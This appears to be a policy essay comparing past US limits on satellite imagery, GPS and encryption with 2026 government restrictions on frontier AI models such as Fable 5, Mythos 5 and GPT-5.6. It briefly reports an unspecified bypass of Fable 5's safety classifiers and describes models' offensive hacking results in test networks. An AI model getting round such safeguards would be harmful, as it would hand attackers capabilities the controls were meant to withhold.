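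That understates what the Emirates gained. Finland could refuse to supply another satellite, but the Emirates, unlike a customer of Planet, decide where the existing ones point and who sees the pictures. They depend on a foreign supplier again when a satellite wears out, much as India could build its own supercomputers in the 1990s but had to keep buying American processors. A country with several working satellites at least has time to look for another supplier. Saudi Arabia is in a weaker position if it relies on Turkey for images, since Turkey could refuse to share them during a crisis.

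American companies may lose customers as a result. After the United States cut off Ukraine's access in 2025, Vantor and similar firms noticed more foreign governments asking about having their own satellites and sources of images. Some experts told CJR that the 2026 restrictions could push more buyers towards non-American suppliers. Greer's Common Space wants to launch a satellite for journalists and aid organisations, but it still needs money and a base in a country beyond American control.

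### The House committee's request

Some members of Congress wanted tighter restrictions. The House Intelligence Committee asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole commercial imaging industry, especially the companies that regularly supply the government. The plan was meant to give officials more control over the content of images sold worldwide, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report published on 2 December.

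The committee's plan would reverse much of the 2020 licensing rule, which relaxed controls on American satellites when foreign ones could take comparable pictures. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily provide its own images of the same places. The plan could not stop that, and if it made American companies less reliable, more of their customers might buy from China or Europe.

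Written rules could still improve on the request of April 2026. They could set a short delay for images of ships and aircraft and a long one for everything else, include an end date, and require officials to explain any extension. Companies could then show the rules to their customers, and journalists would know when to expect the images.

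## Restrictions on frontier AI models up to December 2026

In June 2026, while Planet was withholding satellite images at the US government's request, the government also intervened in the release of AI models. It ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two models, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit who could use another. Until then, American developers had mostly decided for themselves how widely to release their models.

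### GPT-2 and the 2025 rule on model weights

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text in the same style. In February it described the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights, but published only a version with 124 million. It feared that people would use the full model to write fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

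By then OpenAI was no longer the only source, because two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own version of the same size in August, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The lack of misuse could mean that the delay had worked or that the model had never been very dangerous. OpenAI could not have reversed any of the stages, because each one made weights public.

The Biden administration tried to restrict weights by law in January 2025, days before it left office. Its AI Diffusion Rule dealt mainly with chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of models whose training had taken more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If 10,000 chips each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would need about 116 days at full speed to do that much work:

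10²⁶ ÷ (10⁴ × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds

The rule exempted published weights and any unpublished model less powerful than the best published one. The exemption would have automatically covered more unpublished models as published ones improved, whereas the supercomputer thresholds rose only when officials raised them.

In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it was withdrawing the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed it and confirmed that the government had never enforced it. Even if enforced, the rule would not have stopped foreigners from using a hosted model, because it covered only copies of the weights.

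### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to offer it to the public. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic gave access to a few dozen security vendors, large technology companies and the US government through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model reportedly found flaws that human researchers had missed for decades in widely used systems.

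Glasswing was a tiered-access programme that Anthropic, a private company, chose to set up. The same ability helps attackers and defenders, so Anthropic gave it to defenders first, to let them repair their systems before anyone hostile had a comparable model. This works only if defenders finish their repairs before other developers catch up. The programme also did little for organisations outside it, such as small hospitals, unless they used software that a member had fixed.

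### The executive order of 2 June

The announcement of Mythos alarmed the White House, which had until then promised to keep out of the industry's way. Over the following weeks Anthropic worked with officials on a new policy, and President Trump signed it on 2 June as Executive Order 14409. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

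1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of cybersecurity ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

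The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order set no limit on how long they could have it before everyone else. However, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, described this as vetting for up to a month before public release.

The order also directed officials to help smaller defenders, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A new clearinghouse would coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

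Participation was voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that there could be gaps if important developers declined, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. It adds that storing sensitive model details in government systems could attract hackers. Because the threshold was classified, developers had to ask whether their models qualified, whereas computer exporters in the 1990s could look up the limit.

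### One model, two products

On 9 June Anthropic released two products that shared an underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stricter safeguards.

The main safeguard described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's output. If they detect possibly dangerous security work, they block the request, and an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic made the classifiers block many requests that were probably harmless, so that anything they missed would usually be harmless too.

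This made Fable 5 less useful to programmers, who often have to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and admitted that this policy somewhat hurt its standing with customers.

HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had shown the government the model before releasing it. So the company had done much of what the executive order asked for before the framework existed.

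### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to HSF Kramer, the company had 90 minutes to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reported that a US official later confirmed the order.

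*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British security institute RUSI, reports that the stated reason for restriction was concern about "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The phrase comes from the 2018 export control act.

The operator of a hosted model can usually tell roughly where a request comes from, but the order restricted access by nationality. It allowed an American in Paris to use Fable 5 but not a French engineer in Boston. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic later updated its privacy policy to say that it might collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably so that it could obey such an order without shutting out Americans.

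### Who kept access in June

| Users | 12 to 25 June | 26 to 30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 customers | No access | No access | Access restored worldwide |
| Mythos 5 partners | No access | About 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access | Access restored, with talks on adding more partners |
| Customers of Anthropic's other models | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

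The order did not affect Opus 4.8 or, presumably, Mythos Preview, since it named only the two new products. Competing models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also stayed on sale.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for "trusted cyber defenders", while Fable 5 remained unavailable (Constantin, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, 2026). *Trump Administration likely to unblock Anthropic Fable 5 soon* (The News International, 2026) put the number of companies and agencies at roughly 100. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but officials could check 100 organisations, whereas Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

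Foreign members of Glasswing waited longer than American ones. When the order ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more partners, American and foreign. In *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) expected each product to return to its own users. But their news site, Nextgov, had reported in June that parts of the NSA were losing Mythos 5 amid a separate dispute over whether Anthropic was a safe supplier.

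### Two accounts of the reason

Both sides agreed that somebody had reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagreed about how serious it was. The report came from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power.

The letter to Anthropic gave no details of the government's concern. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, for the government's account. Sacks said that the bypass could help someone make a working cyber weapon, that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that Anthropic refused. He described the export order as a last resort.

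Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It called the problem narrow and said that other models on the market could find the same software flaws. It argued that if officials applied the same standard to everyone, frontier developers would have to stop almost all new releases.

Anthropic's case is better documented. The company later named the models it had compared with Fable 5, several of them older and weaker, and said that testers at the Commerce Department's AI centre considered both the original and the revised safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* reported that a group of cybersecurity leaders also urged the government to reverse the order. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government did not separately report its testers' opinion. A harmless result in one test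 also does not prove that a bypass could never produce a dangerous one, which may be why officials did not want to wait.

Some people suspected that the export order was revenge against Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the armed forces use its models for fully automated killing or mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. The limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 two weeks later make revenge less convincing as the whole explanation, because OpenAI was on good enough terms with the Pentagon to have a contract for classified work. However, the government made a request to OpenAI before GPT-5.6 was released, whereas it ordered Anthropic to restrict a model that was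 already released.

### What Anthropic promised

The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic published four:

- It would give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and its staff would help them test the models and their safeguards.
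- It would tell officials promptly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and show them its reports on threats before publication.
- It would assign teams and a significant amount of computing power to joint research.
- It would work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. As a result, Fable 5 interrupted more harmless programming work.

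Some of the commitments continued testing arrangements that were nearly two years old, so it is hard to tell how much more the government got from the order than it could have got by asking. The published list has no deadlines or penalties. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 widely available on 26 June, but at the government's request it instead offered a preview to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said it was cooperating because this was the best way to get the models to more people, but that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared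 OpenAI for a broad launch.

OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation, while RANE, a risk consultancy, wrote that the government had vetted the partners. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes a government list of documents that supports RANE's version. Between 25 June and 17 September, officials working from confidential customer lists sent AI companies 28 messages naming partners the government had cleared for early access to a model. The description does not name the models, but the first message is dated the day before OpenAI's preview.

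### Whether using a hosted model is an export

An export control can apply to a hosted model only if something is exported. Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three things the Commerce Department might have been trying to control.

| What the government might control | Whom this would affect | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign buyers of a copy, and foreign employees with access to the weights | Ordinary customers never receive the weights |
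| Answers that could help with cyberattacks | Foreign users who receive such answers | It would justify a ban on all use only if the safeguards did not work |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Using American software over the internet has not traditionally counted as an export |

Model weights fit the law best, since the 2025 rule had already treated them as something that could need a licence. But this would not justify barring an ordinary customer in Berlin.

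Controlling the answers is harder to justify. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. An answer that explained how to build such software could therefore count as an export if it went to a foreigner, but a recipe or a translated letter could not. To justify a complete ban on this basis, the government would have to argue that Anthropic could not reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

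The broadest theory, that any foreign use is an export, has the weakest support. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that the House thought existing law did not cover such use. But legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt, and a vote in one chamber does not settle what the law already meant.

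A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote access to advanced chips by controlling where they are shipped. Exporters need a licence to send the chips to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents this as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting computers in a third country. Shipping chips is clearly an export, so the department did not have to settle whether it can license remote use itself. It could have written a simpler rule covering any remote use by a foreigner, which suggests that it was not confident it had the authority. This is only indirect evidence about AI models, which the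 rule does not address in the same way.

The June order also denied access to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The deemed export rule gives the government a better argument for this restriction, since an engineer who can inspect the weights has access to the technology. But an employee who only sends the model questions learns no more about how to build it than a customer does. Anthropic quoted the order as covering "any foreign national", so it is unclear whether the order exempted permanent residents, as the deemed export rule normally does.

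Rozenshtein warned that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and make it harder for American developers to recruit abroad. It would also have been awkward for customers. The law firm Baker McKenzie advised American companies to find out which of their staff could legally use a model if a developer restored it for Americans only.

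Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court, but Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government, saying the order had significantly harmed its business by cutting off its Canadian teams. The order ended about a week after news of the lawsuit appeared, which may have left the court with little to decide.

### The argument that this is licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the restrictions as a "de facto" licensing system. He made the argument in August in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), and more briefly in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare. He wrote that no single action created a licensing system, but that three together amounted to one: the government forced Anthropic to withdraw a released model, OpenAI then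 held back a model when asked, and officials later approved that model's wider release. He argued that after what had happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat a request as optional.

The argument also has support on the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited preview, said the executive order was really setting up an involuntary preapproval system.

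The government maintains that the framework is voluntary. Under section 3(c) of the executive order, nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute authorising it. But section 3(c) does not stop officials from using their powers under other laws, and ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic.

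Conner's description fits some of the evidence better than the rest. Anthropic showed Fable 5 to officials before releasing it, and they did not stop the release, so the company apparently did not need advance permission. The document list shows that officials cleared individual partners for early access, but the executive order had openly provided for choosing partners jointly, and a developer could in principle decline to take part. The best evidence for Conner's description comes from Sacks. If his account is right, Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and then received a legally binding order. A developer that knows this would take a large risk by refusing the next request.

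Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, but he wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies go to court. He warns that under the present arrangement, a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other, or delay one company's release while approving a competitor's. Anthropic had also called for a power to block unsafe models, through a process set out in law. Both agree with the government that such a power may be necessary, and their main complaint is that it has no public rules.

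### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework around the start of August and decided to show it only to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials went through it with industry representatives on 4 August. Conner's Lawfare article in October listed basic questions that outsiders still could not answer, including which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether developers could share models with foreign governments.

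On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found that they revealed very little (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and in September the two sides reached an agreement about the documents. But on 30 October the government refused to produce the key ones (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

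It withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny reports that these were the framework, a draft executive order that discussed legal authority, and the 28 messages about trusted partners. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Officials said that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". They also cited exemptions for legal advice and confidential business information.

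There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A hostile government could learn what American officials worry about, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Customer lists may also deserve protection. There seems to be less reason to keep secret how long a review can last, who makes the decision or whether a company can appeal. The government published its 2000 rules for shutter control, which covered similar questions about satellite companies.

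### What the developers gained and lost

Anthropic lost 18 days of sales of its newest public model, and its customers learned that the government could make a product unavailable in an evening. Baker McKenzie advised companies to prepare for losing access to a model and, where feasible, to arrange alternatives from other developers, although this could be expensive. Customers who arrange alternatives have less reason to stay with Anthropic. OpenAI lost at least 12 days of general sales of GPT-5.6, but its customers did not lose a model they already relied on.

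The secrecy may help large developers. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that they have been able to read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Companies that know what officials will examine can prepare months ahead, but smaller ones may discover the requirements only when they are ready to release a model. The trusted partners also benefit because they can repair their systems or develop products with the new model before their competitors get it.

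Developers may also limit a release because they are short of computing power. Every answer from a hosted model takes up chips that the developer could use to serve other customers or train its next model. If a developer does not have enough chips to serve everybody, it loses fewer sales by excluding some customers than the number excluded would suggest.

When Fable 5 returned, many of Anthropic's subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on it, and after 7 July they had to use separate credits. Anthropic did not say why, but it would have had less reason to ration the model if it had plenty of spare chips, and it had promised some of its computing power to the government. The high cost of running such a large model may also have contributed.

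A shortage of chips may have made it easier for Anthropic to keep Mythos Preview from the public in April, although the model's hacking ability was a sufficient reason on its own. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each reason mattered, because either one would have led Anthropic to limit access to the same small group of customers. OpenAI could not have saved chips by withholding GPT-2's weights in 2019, because people who downloaded them would have run the model on their own computers.

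## What the earlier cases suggest about access to AI models

The export order against Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, whereas the United States degraded civilian GPS for ten years and licensed supercomputer exports for even longer. But in the few months between April and July 2026, one developer's own decision, a government order and a government request each kept a new model from most of the people who wanted it.

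| Case | Means of restriction | Who decided | Substitutes | Duration | What ended or loosened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers | Export licences above a speed limit | US government, under rules from Congress | Weaker foreign machines, clusters of ordinary computers | From the Cold War, much narrower after 2006 | Officials stopped controlling what buyers could assemble from parts |
| Civilian GPS | Deliberate error in the signal | The Pentagon, later the president | Differential GPS | March 1990 to May 2000 | Local jamming, and the benefits to civilians |
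| Encryption | Weak keys in exported software | State Department and NSA, later the Commerce Department | Free and foreign programs | 1992 to 2000 for 40-bit keys | Business, lawsuits and foreign software |
| Images of Afghanistan | Exclusive purchase | The Pentagon and Space Imaging | Older or less sharp images | About three months | The contract lapsed |
| Images of Israel | Limit on sharpness | Congress, with the Commerce Department setting the figure | Foreign satellites | 2 metres until 2020, then 0.4 | Foreign firms sold sharper images |
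| Images of the Middle East | Request to satellite companies | US government and the companies | European, Chinese and Russian images | Since March 2026, looser from July | Has not fully ended |
| Mythos Preview | Developer chose the users | Anthropic | Competing models within three months | Two months until a public model of the same class | Stricter safeguards in Fable 5 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export order | Commerce Department | Older and competing models | 18 days | Anthropic's security commitments |
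| GPT-5.6 | Request to limit the release | US government and OpenAI | Older and competing models | At least 12 days | Government clearance |

Buyers found some kind of substitute in every case, but this did not always determine how long the restriction lasted. Officials can keep a restriction long after it has stopped doing much good. The Coast Guard was broadcasting GPS corrections within five months of the first deliberate error, but the Pentagon kept adding the error for almost ten more years. The 2-metre limit on images of Israel stayed in place after the launch of several foreign satellites that took sharper images.

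### How quickly substitutes for AI models appear

People who cannot use one hosted model have two main alternatives: a competitor's hosted model, or an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

Competitors caught up with Mythos Preview quickly. In April it became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built as a test. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 only 80 days after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview. By July GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated company network too, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress.)

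Newer models soon overtook both of these. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. This network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and GPT-5.6 Sol had never got through it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network, so a real company might be harder to attack. Even so, by December the best models were well ahead of the hacking ability that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to sell in April.

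Open-weight models take longer to catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, it scored higher than Fable 5, which Anthropic had released 148 days earlier. Epoch AI, using its own general index, puts the average gap since January at four months.

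These indexes do not specifically measure hacking, which was what worried the government in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Clark (2026), who works at Anthropic, notes in *Import AI 465* that this estimate comes from 70 tests of narrow skills, and that the gap is somewhat longer for attacks with many steps. The American and British testing institutes examined an earlier Kimi model in July and found it well below the latest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). TechInformed reported that it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5.

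Other estimates are longer. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a gap of seven months for Chinese models, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests it could grow to nine months.

It also matters which ability the restriction is meant to protect. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measured how well a model could exploit software flaws, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. In curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A security start-up said that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws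 Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw in code that somebody has already picked out is easier than finding it in a large program, but substitutes for part of what Anthropic was withholding may have existed from the start.

### What six months of restriction denies a rival

Suppose a developer finishes a model and its government keeps foreigners from using it for six months. A rival that trails by *L* months will have its own equivalent after *L* months. The restriction therefore denies it the model for

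months denied = the smaller of *L* and the length of the restriction

| Rival's lag (months) | Denied by a six-month restriction (months) | Denied by a twelve-month restriction (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 12 | 6 | 12 |

Extending the restriction from six months to a year gains nothing against the rival three months behind, one month against the rival seven months behind, and six months against the rival twelve months behind. The extension therefore helps least against the closest rivals, which tend to be the ones that worry a government most.

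A model that is ahead of the trend takes longer to match. If open-weight developers trail by four to seven months on hacking and keep to the old trend, they would need another seven months to match Mythos Preview, or 11 to 14 months in all. They would then match it between March and June 2027, or between November 2026 and December 2027 using Epoch AI's confidence interval. Epoch AI wrote in July that it was hard to know how long open-weight models would take to catch up, because Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to break the earlier trend.

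The same lag also means more when progress is fast. IAPS cites a British government estimate that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. At the old pace, a rival eight months behind had half the leader's ability. At the new pace, a rival five and a half months behind has

2^(−5.5/4) ≈ 39 percent

The midpoint of the range that Britain's AISI gives for how far open-weight models trail the best models fell from eight months in its older estimate to five and a half in its newer one. If AISI is right, open-weight models may be fewer months behind the best models than before, but further behind in ability.

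### Whether a short delay is worth having

A delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it, and there is some evidence that they did. Epoch AI found that the number of serious software flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Subsidies may explain part of the increase, because Anthropic provided up to $100 million of free use. In July, Epoch AI still thought the restricted models had probably been good for security so far.

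The repairs continued into the autumn. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) adds that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

Three weeks later the NCSC did report "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used cheap open-weight models or bought access to hosted models from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Restricting the best models would have done little to stop these attacks. The illegal resellers resemble the distributors who made exported computers hard to track in the 1990s.

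*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (Stimson Center, 2026) argues from this sort of evidence that restriction works only briefly and distracts from repairing systems. Finding a flaw does not fix it, and many organisations already have more reports of flaws than they can deal with. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget while tightening access to models. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

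Porteous and Kaplan draw a more favourable conclusion from the GPS case, arguing that Selective Availability, the deliberate error in the civilian signal, was a useful interim measure because it gave the Pentagon time to develop jamming and a better military signal. Their argument is partly convincing, but a delay helps only if the time is used well, and the 1995 reviewers had worried that the Pentagon was relying on the error instead of preparing for its end. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a related warning from the NCSC's Dave Chismon that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

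A few months could also matter because a model may speed up the research that produces its successor. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of its developer's research, while a rival three months behind continues at the ordinary pace. After six months the developer has made twelve months of ordinary progress and the rival has made six, so the gap has grown from three months to nine. Access to accurate GPS positions did not help anyone design the next satellite in this way. In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government for tools to pace automated AI development, so people close to the work take the possibility of such a speedup seriously. But most of this gain comes from the developer's use of its own model. Keeping the model from foreign customers adds to the developer's lead only if they would have used it for AI research.

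### Whether denial makes others build their own

India built its own computers after the United States refused it a Cray, and Europe built Galileo after a decade of degraded GPS. But India's computers used American processors, and Europe would probably have wanted its own satellites anyway. More recently, after decades of slow progress in chipmaking, China tried much harder when the United States restricted its access. The United States likewise looked for new sources of rare earth minerals when China threatened to withhold them.

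The June order gave foreign governments a similar reason to act, but much of what followed was talk. European leaders met President Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in France that month. RUSI reports that they did not discuss the order and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

The European Commission also announced a "technological sovereignty" package, including a proposed law to expand Europe's computing infrastructure. A British group that included the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said it would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI gives no budget for either plan and does not say that the order caused them. A legislative package usually takes far longer than a few weeks to prepare. Other projects certainly predated the order, such as Latam-GPT, a Latin American model that Chile's president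 had announced in February. None of these examples is evidence that the order led to new spending.

Switching to somebody else's model is easier than building one. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. Since 1 December, foreign companies have also been able to download Amazon's Ergo, whose overall score is at the level Fable 5 reached in June. Neither Amazon nor the US government can switch off a downloaded copy. But a foreign company would still need chips to run it, and the United States controls exports of the best ones, so the company might end up in much the same position as India did with its processors.

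In *Cut Off*, Leicht doubts that middle-sized countries can currently build their own frontier models. He suggests that they offer American firms cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access. If Washington then tried to cut a country off, American companies with expensive data centres there would have a reason to object. For most countries, this seems more realistic than building a national frontier model, but it depends on those companies being willing to oppose their own government.

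### When a request is enough

Planet withheld its images of the Middle East and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 when the government asked them to. In both cases, the government got the restrictions it wanted without having to defend an order in court.

RUSI says AI companies might agree to show officials their models early because contracts with the American security establishment can be lucrative, and a company may gain more from being a trusted partner than it loses by giving early access. Each developer also negotiates alone, with no published standard to point to, so refusing is hard. RUSI thinks a shared standard would help developers resist pressure.

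Anthropic is the best counterexample. It had refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models, and if David Sacks's account is right, it also refused a request to fix or withdraw Fable 5. The government then needed a legal order. Commercial and legal pressure are also hard to separate in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI received its request two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. A developer with a huge number of private customers probably depends less on the government than Planet does.

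Foreign customers can press firms to keep access open. In 2025, after President Trump's tariffs had alarmed European customers, Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. The promise covers only orders, so it would not apply to a request like the one to Planet or OpenAI.

### What a leader gains by opening up

The United States seems to have gained a great deal from free GPS. Porteous and Kaplan cite a Commerce Department estimate of $1.4 trillion in benefits to the American economy, though this covers all of GPS, not just the extra accuracy after 2000. Merten sees the loosening of satellite-image rules as a similar success and offers the looser rules as a blueprint for other dual-use industries, including AI. He wrote in July 2025, before the government showed that it could get around them by making a request.

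The Stimson Center argues that the United States should support open-weight AI models because foreign users can adapt them cheaply to local needs. China already supplies good ones, and Washington will lose influence if it does not compete. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams 2026) also warns that the American focus on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

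The comparison with GPS is weaker here because an additional receiver costs the Air Force nothing, whereas every answer from an AI model uses scarce chips. Leicht therefore expects access to the newest models to become scarcer. He expects this despite falling prices, because only last year's abilities are getting cheaper, while the newest models keep getting more expensive to run. He also expects the US government to use access as leverage in disputes over other issues, such as trade.

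Selling access may also help rivals catch up through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, of distilling Anthropic's model. If Chinese developers do rely on distillation, their lag depends partly on how much access they get, so the simple calculation of months denied understates a restriction's effect. Ahmed cites export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation as reasons Chinese models may fall further behind.

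Opening up access to an AI model can mean selling a hosted version widely or publishing its weights. Selling hosted access widely is like GPS after May 2000, when everyone got the better signal but the Pentagon could still jam it. Once weights are published, they resemble PGP, the encryption program that the government could not get back after people had copied it. According to The Decoder, AISI describes the danger from open-weight models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The benefits of free GPS are therefore a fairly good argument for selling hosted models to foreigners, but a poor one for publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

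### Where the comparisons break down

Differential GPS worked because neighbouring receivers had almost the same error, but the host of an AI model can treat two customers differently without telling either. Anthropic normally told users when Fable 5's safeguards had passed a request to an older model, but at first it hid the switch if the request looked like distillation. AI researchers objected, and on 11 June Anthropic apologised and began telling those users too, according to the Stimson Center.

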